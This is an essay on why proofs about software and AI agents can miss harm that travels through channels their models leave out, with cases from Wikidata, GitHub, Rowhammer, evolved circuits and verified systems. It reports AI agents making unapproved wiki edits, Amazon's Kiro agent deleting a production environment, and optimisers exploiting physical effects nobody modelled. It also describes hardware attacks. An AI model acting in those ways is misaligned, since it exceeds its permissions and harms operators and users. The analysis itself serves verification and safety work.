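Replication, or keeping several copies of the same data, creates a less obvious route to harm. Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, has a separate query service with its own copy of the data. Edits go to the original first and then to the copy. According to an engineer's comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*, Wikidata starts to throttle bots when the copy stays more than ten minutes behind. Enough reading from the copy can make it fall behind and so slow down writing to the original. The throttle affects only bots that respect the convention.

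Customers of the same service usually share its machines. Between late November and early December 2025, museum-digital (2025), an online platform for museum collections, had its least stable week in about four years. It named increasingly aggressive scraping (bulk copying) as one of two causes. Its traffic had risen from 10–30 requests a second a year earlier to 500–700. A museum using the platform could not have prevented this by choosing its own agents carefully.

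### Two agents, each harmless alone

Agents that are each proved harmless alone may do harm together. Suppose a disk has 20 GB free and the payroll program needs 1 GB. We prove that agents A and B each write at most 12 GB. Either agent alone leaves at least 8 GB, enough for payroll, but together they can fill the disk and leave payroll no space.

Separation logic has a rule for combining proofs of programs that run at the same time, written c₁ ∥ c₂. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) explains its condition, which is that memory must split into two parts, one satisfying each program's requirements. In symbols,

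from {p₁} c₁ {q₁} and {p₂} c₂ {q₂}, infer {p₁ ∗ p₂} c₁ ∥ c₂ {q₁ ∗ q₂}.

With credits, A and B each require 12 GB, or 24 GB together. Only 20 GB exist, so the starting condition is false and the combined theorem doesn't apply. *Independence and concurrent separation logic* (2008) explains that ownership lets such proofs combine. A statement about one program should stay true even when unknown other programs run in the same memory, because none of them owns that program's part of the memory.

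Two agents can also do harm without using up anything. Suppose disks X and Y each hold a backup of the payroll files, and two agents have the job of removing duplicates. Agent A deletes the backup on X if there is one on Y. Agent B deletes the backup on Y if there is one on X. Let x and y be 1 if the backup on that disk exists and 0 if not. The protected condition is x + y ≥ 1, meaning that at least one backup survives. Each agent alone preserves it, since each deletes a backup only after finding the other. But they may run as follows:

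1. A finds a backup on Y.
2. B finds a backup on X.
3. A deletes the backup on X.
4. B deletes the backup on Y.

Now x + y = 0. A limit on how much each agent may delete wouldn't help, because each deletes only one file.

Adding both agents to the model may not reveal the problem either. If the model treats checking and deleting as a single step, it leaves out the gap between them. Whichever agent goes second then finds no other backup and stops, so the proof succeeds. The rule for parallel programs avoids this mistake because each agent's proof requires ownership of both x and y, and the two agents can't both own the same cells. Coverage, as Ciliberto and colleagues define it, would also expose the problem, because the real effects of A's call include whatever B does while the call is running.

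### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata's query service partly failed for almost four days in May 2026. Novaknown, citing Wikimedia's incident report, reports that the outage lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 on 11 May. At the worst point, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers were answering with data more than 20 hours old.

The engineers' notes, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), describe a chain of effects that began with reading:

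1. Programs that were scraping data sent so many queries that the database behind the query service became overloaded.
2. The service's throttle started rejecting requests, including those from the program that copies new edits into the database.
3. The copy fell further and further behind Wikidata itself.
4. The lag triggered the protection that throttles requests to wikidata.org.

None of the queries changed a fact in Wikidata, so a frame condition for the query tool would have been true throughout. But people who relied on the copy got outdated facts, and some requests to the original site were delayed.

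The engineers based their first rate limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers. They found it only on the Monday, by studying the service's own logs. They also had a simple patch that would have exempted the updating program from the throttle, but they had not worked out its indirect effects and chose not to deploy it just before a weekend.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported that AI agents which the foundation believes OpenAI operated had sent the query service hundreds of thousands of queries, and that this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. In their notes, the engineers attribute the outage to scrapers and don't mention OpenAI. Even 900,000 queries, if they had all fallen within the outage, would come to fewer than three a second, so how much the agents contributed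 depends on when they sent the queries and how much work each one took. Wikimedia was under heavy load anyway, with bots causing 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic in 2025.

If the agents did contribute, they did so through an unmodeled channel. The query service is open to the public, so a check on who may send a query would not have stopped them. The same agents also edited Wikimedia's wikis, but the problem there was a lack of permission. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, bots may edit Wikipedia only with the community's approval, and nobody had sought it. A few of the edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other websites. An accurate model of editing, with a rule against unapproved edits, would have ruled out these edits.

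### GitHub's growth and Amazon's Kiro

The evidence from GitHub concerns the combined effect of many agents. In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. Fedorov said the main reason was a rapid change in how people build software, with work by agents accelerating sharply since December. In a separate post about three major incidents in February and March, GitHub said that very rapid growth had exposed limits in its systems. Together the two accounts suggest that agents helped to cause those outages, though GitHub does not say so. GitHub (2026) reported five more incidents in August.

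If agents did contribute, tighter permissions would not have helped, because users had authorised the work. A proof about one agent's pull request would not have covered everyone else's. One could also call this a shortage of capacity.

GitHub's two incidents in late April had other causes. One was an overload that GitHub attributed to a likely attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The other was a bug in the merge queue, which combines approved changes. When one type of merge handled several pull requests as a group, it could undo changes merged earlier. The bug affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 projects. No AI was to blame, but an agent that merged a correct and authorised change during those hours could have erased a colleague's work. A proof that the merge had no side effects would have depended on GitHub's unverified code.

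In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without human intervention. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment of a system that shows customers what they are spending. This interrupted the system for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said the problem was that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It later made peer review mandatory.

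Deleting the environment was the action's intended effect, so no hidden channel was involved. Even in a crude model, a frame condition protecting the environment would have been false for that action, so an attempt to prove it would have failed before Kiro deleted anything.

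## Can physical effects change state that the software model holds fixed?

When an agent fills a disk or slows a server, it harms the payroll data only through another program, which fails to save or finishes late. Some physical effects change stored data directly, even though no program has written to that data.

### Rowhammer

Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and to read any cell, the chip has to switch on a wire that runs along its row. The charge leaks over time, so the memory regularly restores it by refreshing every row. In a fault called Rowhammer, switching one row's wire on and off many times makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

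In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules and flipped bits in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses to a row were enough to flip a bit. At about 50 nanoseconds per access, this takes about 7 milliseconds, and those modules refreshed each row only every 64 milliseconds.

A short program that had no special permissions and only read from memory also flipped bits on ordinary Intel and AMD computers. It read from two rows in turn, which forced the memory to keep opening and closing them. A second program, which read a single address over and over, flipped nothing because its row stayed open. In a model that records only the contents of memory, both programs leave everything unchanged.

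Proofs that keep programs out of each other's memory assume two things that Rowhammer violates. Let m(x) be the contents of address x before an operation and m′(x) the contents afterwards. The assumptions are:

- Reading any address gives m′(x) = m(x) for every x.
- Writing to address a gives m′(x) = m(x) for every x ≠ a.

Rowhammer also breaks the frame rule. The rule relies on a command aborting if it touches a cell outside its own part of memory, but with Rowhammer a command can change an outside cell while touching only its own. This is a failure of coverage if the recorded state is the memory itself. If the recorded state is a log of writes, it is a failure of fidelity, because the bit flip leaves no entry. seL4's proofs exclude the problem by assuming that the hardware works correctly.

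Besides changing data such as a salary, a bit flip can corrupt the page tables, which are stored in memory and which the processor uses to look up the physical memory each program may use. A flip in the wrong entry can give a program access to memory that isn't its own. This can happen without an attacker. *HammerSim* (2026) reports that harmless programs under normal workloads have flipped bits by accident.

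### Current memory and graphics processors

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zürich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack on the current generation of main memory, DDR5. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that Phoenix worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and took full control of a computer in under two minutes. The ETH group said that the error correction built into DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025).

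A more thorough defence is to count how often each row opens. *PVAC* (2026) explains that no bits flip while the count stays below a threshold, so refreshing the neighbouring rows before the count reaches that threshold prevents flips. The DDR5 standard has included a counter for every row since April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026), but Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says that current DDR5 systems lack support for the counters.

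It is unclear how many computers are vulnerable today. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, found bit flips in 12.5% of the 1,006 data sets that their automated test produced from 822 systems. The lower rate doesn't mean the problem has shrunk since 2014, because Kim and colleagues controlled the memory modules directly with special hardware, while the newer test had to work on whatever computer it ran on. Heckel and colleagues think overcoming the technical obstacles they met could double the number of systems found to be susceptible.

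Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory and used it to reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two.

That advice worked for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. With so many flips, some blocks contain two or three. When they turned error correction on for one of the cards, the A6000, double flips crashed it about once an hour. They also used the flips to take full control of the host computer. Detecting a double flip didn't prevent this, because the corrupted data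 stayed usable for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped the program.

An agent allowed to run its own GPU programs on one of these cards already has all the permissions the attack requires. But Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on the cards they tested with HBM, the type of memory in most data-centre AI chips. Earlier in 2026, Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

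### Circuits that nobody designed

People who use Rowhammer know roughly how memory works, but a search process can come to rely on a physical effect that nobody knows about.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit produced by artificial evolution on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This is hard because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones take 100,000 times as long to repeat.

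Thompson started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it the tones for five seconds and scored the output. The program copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from high scorers, with random mutations. After about 4,100 generations the circuit worked perfectly.

He then tried to find out which cells the circuit used. First he traced the wiring and discarded every cell with no connected path to the output. He assumed that any input to a cell might affect its output, even where the cell's logic ruled this out. This amounts to a small proof that the discarded cells have no effect, and it over-approximates, as a sound model should. Next he tested the result by fixing cells at constant values on the real chip. Some of the discarded cells did affect the circuit. Fixing one of them badly degraded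 its performance, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything.

Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He had allowed for every possible behaviour along the wires he traced, but the influence didn't travel along those wires. The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked across the 10 °C range the chip had experienced during the experiment but began to make mistakes outside it.

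*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. He used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which normally set the timing. Rewarding oscillation alone did not get evolution started, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs succeeded.

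Some of the high-scoring circuits were radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating themselves. The signals were steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial.

Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because current flowed to earth through it. Layzell also tried enlarging the model by simulating an evolved oscillator with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, but the simulation failed to oscillate.

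Human designers rarely find such effects because they work to exclude them. As Thompson explains, nobody can design a circuit while considering every electrical interaction in it. Engineers therefore divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and avoid arrangements that would make this simple model false. An evolutionary search has no such model. It tries a configuration on the real device and keeps it if the score rises, whatever the reason.

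The search has to run on real hardware because, as Bird and Layzell point out, a simulation contains only the interactions its author put in. It also needs many trials, about 250,000 in Thompson's case, and a score that rises in small steps. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a fixed voltage.

Both experiments are evidence that optimisers find unmodeled channels, but neither damaged anything, so they don't show that the channels lead to harm. Most AI agents are never scored on the physical behaviour of the machine they run on. But an agent that speeds up programs by running thousands of variants on a server and keeping the fastest is in much the same position as Thompson's search. The agent could settle on a variant that is fast because it pushes another program's data out of the cache, without representing that fact anywhere.

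### A stability proof and a fast component

Control engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s over adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while steering a machine whose exact properties are unknown. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that such controllers are stable, meaning roughly that nothing in the system grows without limit. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a basic fact about how the machine responds to rapid changes.

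Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happens when that assumption is false. In their main example, the model of the machine is

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where y is the output and u is the control signal. The output should follow a target yₘ, which responds to a command r according to dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r. The controller sets u = k₁r + k₂y. It would match the target exactly with k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = −1, but it doesn't know those values, so it corrects its settings using the error e = y − yₘ:

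dk₁/dt = −re and dk₂/dt = −ye.

To see why this is stable, consider the quantity

V = ½e² + (k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ + 1)².

Working out its rate of change, all the terms that contain k₁ and k₂ cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −3e².

So V never increases. The error and the settings therefore stay bounded, whatever the command and the starting point.

Now suppose that the control signal passes through a fast component before it reaches the machine. The component turns u into v, where

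d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u.

If u is steady, v becomes almost equal to u within half a second, so a designer could easily leave the component out. But the machine now responds to v, and the same calculation gives

dV/dt = −3e² + 2e(v − u).

The new term can be positive, and then V can grow.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated this system with the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The output and the settings grew steadily for several seconds, and then the system became violently unstable. At the command's frequency, the output lags half a cycle behind the control signal, so corrections reinforce the error they should cancel. With a slower command, 0.3 + 2 sin 8t, the system settled down.

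A more worrying failure occurred with a constant command and a small, regular disturbance in the output. The output appeared settled for hundreds of seconds, so a test lasting a few minutes would have found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, k₂ drifted further from its proper value, and the system eventually became unstable. A weaker disturbance only delays this. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so if that remaining disturbance is a tenth as large, failure takes a hundred times as long.

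Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, replied in a commentary printed with the paper. He accepted the simulations but argued that the two settings drifted because a constant command contains too little information to determine both. A command that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine them. If the designer can't choose the command, the controller can add variation of its own, or stop adapting when the data contain no useful information. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that variation helps but warned against treating it as a cure-all, because their first failure occurred with a command that varied a lot, but at the wrong frequency. Åström also worked with Rohrs and Stein on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

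Other researchers changed the rule for adjusting the settings. One method, sigma-modification, constantly pulls the settings back towards zero. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) praises the method's simplicity but notes that it leaves an error whose size depends on the quantity that is unknown to the controller.

In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues put a hard limit on the setting k₂ instead. In the Rohrs example, the fast component makes the system unstable if k₂ is fixed anywhere below about −17, but every negative value is safe in the model that omits this component. They kept k₂ between −16.7 and 16.7, held k₁ at 1.5, and proved that the system stays bounded for any bounded command. When they removed the limit, the system became unstable again.

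Their theorem covers only a stated class of fast omitted components, roughly those that leave the system stable when the setting is at its limit. The original proofs assumed that the real system had no such components, whereas this one requires only that their effects be mild enough, which an engineer can at least hope to check by measurement.

### An action with no physical effect

Every action a computer performs has some physical effect. Even a read that changes no file draws power, warms the processor and drains a little charge from neighbouring rows of memory. If the model included the machine's full physical state, any frame condition under which an action leaves all of that state unchanged would be false.

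A defensible claim has to name a quantity, a tolerance and a period of time. Let q(t) be the quantity at time t if the agent acts, and q₀(t) what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The claim is then

|q(t) − q₀(t)| ≤ ε for every t from 0 to T.

Somebody also has to show that a difference of ε is harmless.

In memory, an approximate claim of this kind can support an exact one. A cell gives the same bit as long as it keeps enough charge, and each refresh restores the charge it has lost. If a row is opened fewer times between refreshes than the threshold, the neighbouring cells lose some charge but their bits stay the same. The software model's claim that a read changes nothing is then true.

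The threshold varies from chip to chip, though, so a claim that is true of a server may become false when somebody replaces its memory. The lowest threshold that Kim and colleagues found was 139,000 accesses. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that smaller cells have sharply reduced it since, and evaluates defences at a threshold of 250.

Some systems have no safe threshold for a single disturbance, because nothing undoes its effect. The drifting controller is one, since no refresh ever returned k₂ to its proper value. A robot arm moving cups around a table can create the same problem. Suppose we have shown that each movement shifts a glass on the table by at most 0.01 mm. Each movement is well within a tolerance of 1 mm, but if the shifts all go the same way, 1,000 movements could carry the glass 10 mm, and it would fall if it started 8 mm from tipping over the edge. We therefore need to bound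 the total shift over the whole day's work. We can keep it within 1 mm over 1,000 movements by limiting each shift to 0.001 mm or by having somebody put the glass back from time to time. A camera that stops the arm once the glass has moved 1 mm would also work, if it reacts quickly enough.

In a data centre, other people's jobs count towards the same threshold, as they did on the shared disk. Suppose a group of servers shares a circuit breaker that trips if they draw more than 10 kW for a minute. The servers are already drawing 9.2 kW. The agent's job only reads files and adds at most 0.5 kW, so one such job won't trip the breaker. Two running together can, and the payroll program then loses power halfway through a save.

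Giving each job a fixed share of the power, like the shares of the disk, would protect the breaker, but it would not limit the room's temperature. Processors slow down when they overheat, as in Hertzbleed, so the payroll program could miss its deadline even if every job stayed within its power limit. The claim would therefore also need a temperature threshold.

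## How often do verified systems fail through what their models left out?

Rowhammer, Hertzbleed and the drifting controller show that an effect left out of the model can make a proven guarantee fail, but not how often this happens in verified software. Several researchers have searched verified systems for faults and mostly found ordinary bugs in unverified code. Of 32 faults from four investigations, at most four came through an unmodeled channel.

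### The verified parts held up well

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that it follows a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, compared the systems, and ran them while a tool duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail.

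Researchers spent more than eight months examining verified systems and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems and found 12 in the protocols, with at least one in each system.

Tests of compilers, which translate programs into machine code, gave a similar result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs for three years and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of the bugs were in CompCert. But Yang and colleagues, quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), say CompCert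 had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. They tested its early-2011 development version for about six CPU-years without finding a wrong translation.

Later tests with the same tool made CompCert stop with internal errors, as a CompCert developer acknowledged in a reply to the blog post *Trust, But Verify*. These errors inconvenience users but don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces a program.

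Ten AI agents built lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, together with proofs in Lean. One theorem states that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test from April 2026. A researcher gave a Claude agent the code without its proofs and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that repeatedly run software on altered inputs. In about 19 hours, they made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

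### Bugs in the surrounding code

Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs.

Many of these were simple mistakes. Verdi's shim, for example, cleared the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another part of the shim treated any failure to open the snapshot as if no snapshot existed. If the operating system was briefly short of memory, a restarting server could silently ignore its saved data and answer as if nothing had ever been stored.

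Verdi also used line breaks to separate commands but did nothing about line breaks inside client data, so a client could put a second command inside the first and the server would execute both. If a verified layer approved an AI agent's request and unverified code then converted it to text in the same way, the agent could get approval for one command and have the server run two.

The test of lean-zip found two faults outside the verified code. One was in its archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved. The parser read a size from the header of a ZIP file and requested that much memory, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed it. Even a proof about the parser could have missed this fault if the proof's model had unlimited memory, as Reynolds's does.

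The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It could then read a much longer file into that space and overwrite the memory after it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

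Bugs of this kind led to a public argument in February 2026 about libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library made by the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) listed faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Given the same starting value, libcrux had produced different keys and signatures on some ARM machines than on other machines. The cause was an unverified substitute for a processor instruction that those ARM machines lacked. In hpke-rs, a message counter was so small that it would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library would then reuse numbers that must never repeat for the encryption to stay secure. Symbolic Software argued that "formally verified" had become a marketing term, and that ordinary testing on more platforms might have caught the ARM bug.

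Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that verified libraries have bugs and need testing. In his experience, the bugs appear in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stay free of them, so reviewers know where to look. His main example was HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years of use, the bugs that users found were mostly in the stubs, though the developers twice had to correct a specification. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

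### Specifications that were wrong or too weak

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors in the part of libcrux described as verified. "CE Labs" is Symbolic Software's name for Cryspen. Two of the errors were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys.

One step of ML-KEM computes qx/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number, where q = 3,329. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, to the numerator, then divide and round down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is about half of q and belongs in a different formula. For x = 0 and d = 10, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 1,664/1,024, which rounds down to 1. The other error was a missing conversion, so the specification added polynomials written in two incompatible forms. Both errors were in the specification,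 and the program that users run was correct.

A program can also satisfy a specification that is too weak. IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and execute it only once, but the specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. With the feature off, a request to add $100 to a salary would add $200 if the network delivered it twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't require each request to be executed exactly once. After the report, they added a comment to the code saying so.

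### One way of using a library

The biggest recent verification project, OSS-Verify, raises the same question of whether people have proved what users need. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, presented it in October 2026. They wanted to verify existing open-source libraries without asking anybody to write specifications, so they used fuzz harnesses, the small programs through which fuzzers already feed random data to a library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

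1. Compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. Automatically generate the theorem that this program never crashes, using formal models of the processor and of Linux.
3. Have a Claude agent write a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and check it with the proof assistant Rocq.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, have it repair the library and prove the theorem for the repaired version.

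The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine. Random testing would be unlikely to trigger it.

Each theorem states that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, for every response from the operating system that the model allows. The model covers only programs that run a single thread and include all their libraries in one file. Each proof also covers only the RISC-V version of the program, but most servers use Intel, AMD or Arm processors, so they run a different translation of the same source code. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic emphasised that the guarantees extend only to the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof.

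Lim and colleagues object to the choice of theorem. Their example is a small library that lets a program read stored data in pieces. Each read should copy no more than the data that remain, but the library mistakenly limits it to the total size of the data. If a program makes two 40-byte reads from 64 bytes of data, the second runs from byte 40 to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end.

The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes them. On a first read, all the data remain, so the mistake makes no difference. The theorem that the harness never crashes is true and can be correctly proved, but any program that reads twice can still trigger the bug. As with the copying job, the harm appears only in a sequence of actions.

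Lim and colleagues made up this library to illustrate the problem, but the harnesses in OSS-Verify are often narrow. Across 29 of the libraries with published proofs, the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers. For the JSON library cJSON, the figure was 6.5%.

They propose replacing them with verification harnesses, which convert the input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skip any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading data before opening it. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They built harnesses with the help of AI agents, and these call 89.3% of the libraries' functions on average. They report that testing the libraries with these harnesses exposed new bugs.

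Nobody has yet proved the new theorems, and they will be harder to prove. A fuzz harness makes a fixed series of calls from a fresh start, but a verification harness requires the prover to find a statement that stays true after any number of legal calls. Here, that statement is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge for others.

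### Proofs that nobody had checked

The third error that Symbolic Software found in libcrux was a false lemma. It states that certain numbers fit in 1 bit, but they are 12-bit numbers that can be as large as 4,095. Somebody apparently copied the lemma from a similar function without updating the bound.

The proof checker should have rejected it, but libcrux's default settings made the checker accept the slowest proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software searched the project and found nothing that turned full checking on. The documentation nevertheless listed that part as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before the team accepts it. Unchecked proofs also explain how the two wrong specifications survived. The program and the specification compute different things, so any attempt to prove they agree should have failed.

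Bhargavan's statement was defensible if "verified code" means the program itself, because none of the three errors made the program compute a wrong result. But a user who relied on the documentation would have trusted proofs that nobody had checked.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar problem in IronFleet. A tool ran the verifier on each file and read its report, but stopped before the line showing whether the underlying prover had crashed. After a crash, the tool reported success, even for a program containing a false assertion. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. The verifier also reported that there were no errors if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS.

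The same thing can happen in pure mathematics. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. By using both versions in one proof, Trail of Bits could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything. This works only if the proof allows Lean to rely on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra axiom. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, was not at fault.

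### The four that the models left out

That leaves four of the bugs in the study by Fonseca and colleagues. They come closest to the unlisted copying job.

One such failure was a crash in Verdi, in code generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries that a lagging server has missed. It calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses stack memory. If the lagging server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack and crashed. The function was correct in the model, where the stack has no limit. Fonseca and colleagues warn that the lagging server could crash all the others in turn.

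Another bug, in Chapar, involved a hidden buffer. If a message was too long for one network packet, sending it failed, but the OCaml library that Chapar used kept the first part in memory, where it could join up with later messages. In one test, the servers accepted and stored data that no client had sent. Of all the bugs in these studies, this is the most like an agent accidentally changing a payroll file, because one client's failed request changed what other clients read.

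Two more failures came from Chapar's assumption that the network delivers every message exactly once. The servers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A lost packet could stop clients of the receiving server from ever seeing an update, and a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network matches their model. They suggested either extending the model to include reordered messages or replacing UDP.

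The two network bugs could also count as bugs in unverified code, if the shim should have provided the reliable network that the proof assumed. That would leave only two unmodeled channels. Two of Verdi's shim bugs could instead count as unmodeled channels, since they involved limits on packet and buffer size that the proof ignored. They fit better under unverified code, because the shim handled those limits wrongly.

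For libcrux and hpke-rs, the fullest count is by Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, describes 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are the three errors already described and a wrong specification of multiplication, which some proofs took as an axiom. (Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives a total of 16 across six of Cryspen's projects.)

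Sorted into the four kinds of failure, with faults in the tools around a proof checker counted as checking failures, the numbers are:

| Systems | Faults | Unmodeled channel | Wrong specification | Unverified code | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 16 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 13 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| lean-zip and the Lean runtime | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
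| Lean's text function (Trail of Bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

CompCert's 11 bugs are not in the table, but they would probably belong with unverified code, because *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* attributes them to the unverified front end, which reads the source code. The library that Lim and colleagues invented would be a case of wrong specification, because the theorem is true of the harness but users needed a theorem about the library.

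### What the testers were looking for

These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the systems are not a random sample and nobody knows how many faults the testers missed. Fonseca and colleagues say that three systems and 16 bugs are too few to generalise from without care. They also advise against comparing their total with the 555 bugs in unverified systems, which have many more features and users.

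The low count of unmodeled channels is especially weak evidence that such channels are rare, because testers mostly find what they look for. Fuzzers detect crashes, memory errors and sometimes wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system and the hardware from their study. None of these investigations measured whether one program could slow another down through the cache or flip bits in the other's memory. Cock and colleagues looked for cache channels on seL4 and found them.

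The counts may also omit such channels because developers have already excluded them from the proofs. For example, a new timing leak in seL4 would not count as a bug in the verified kernel.

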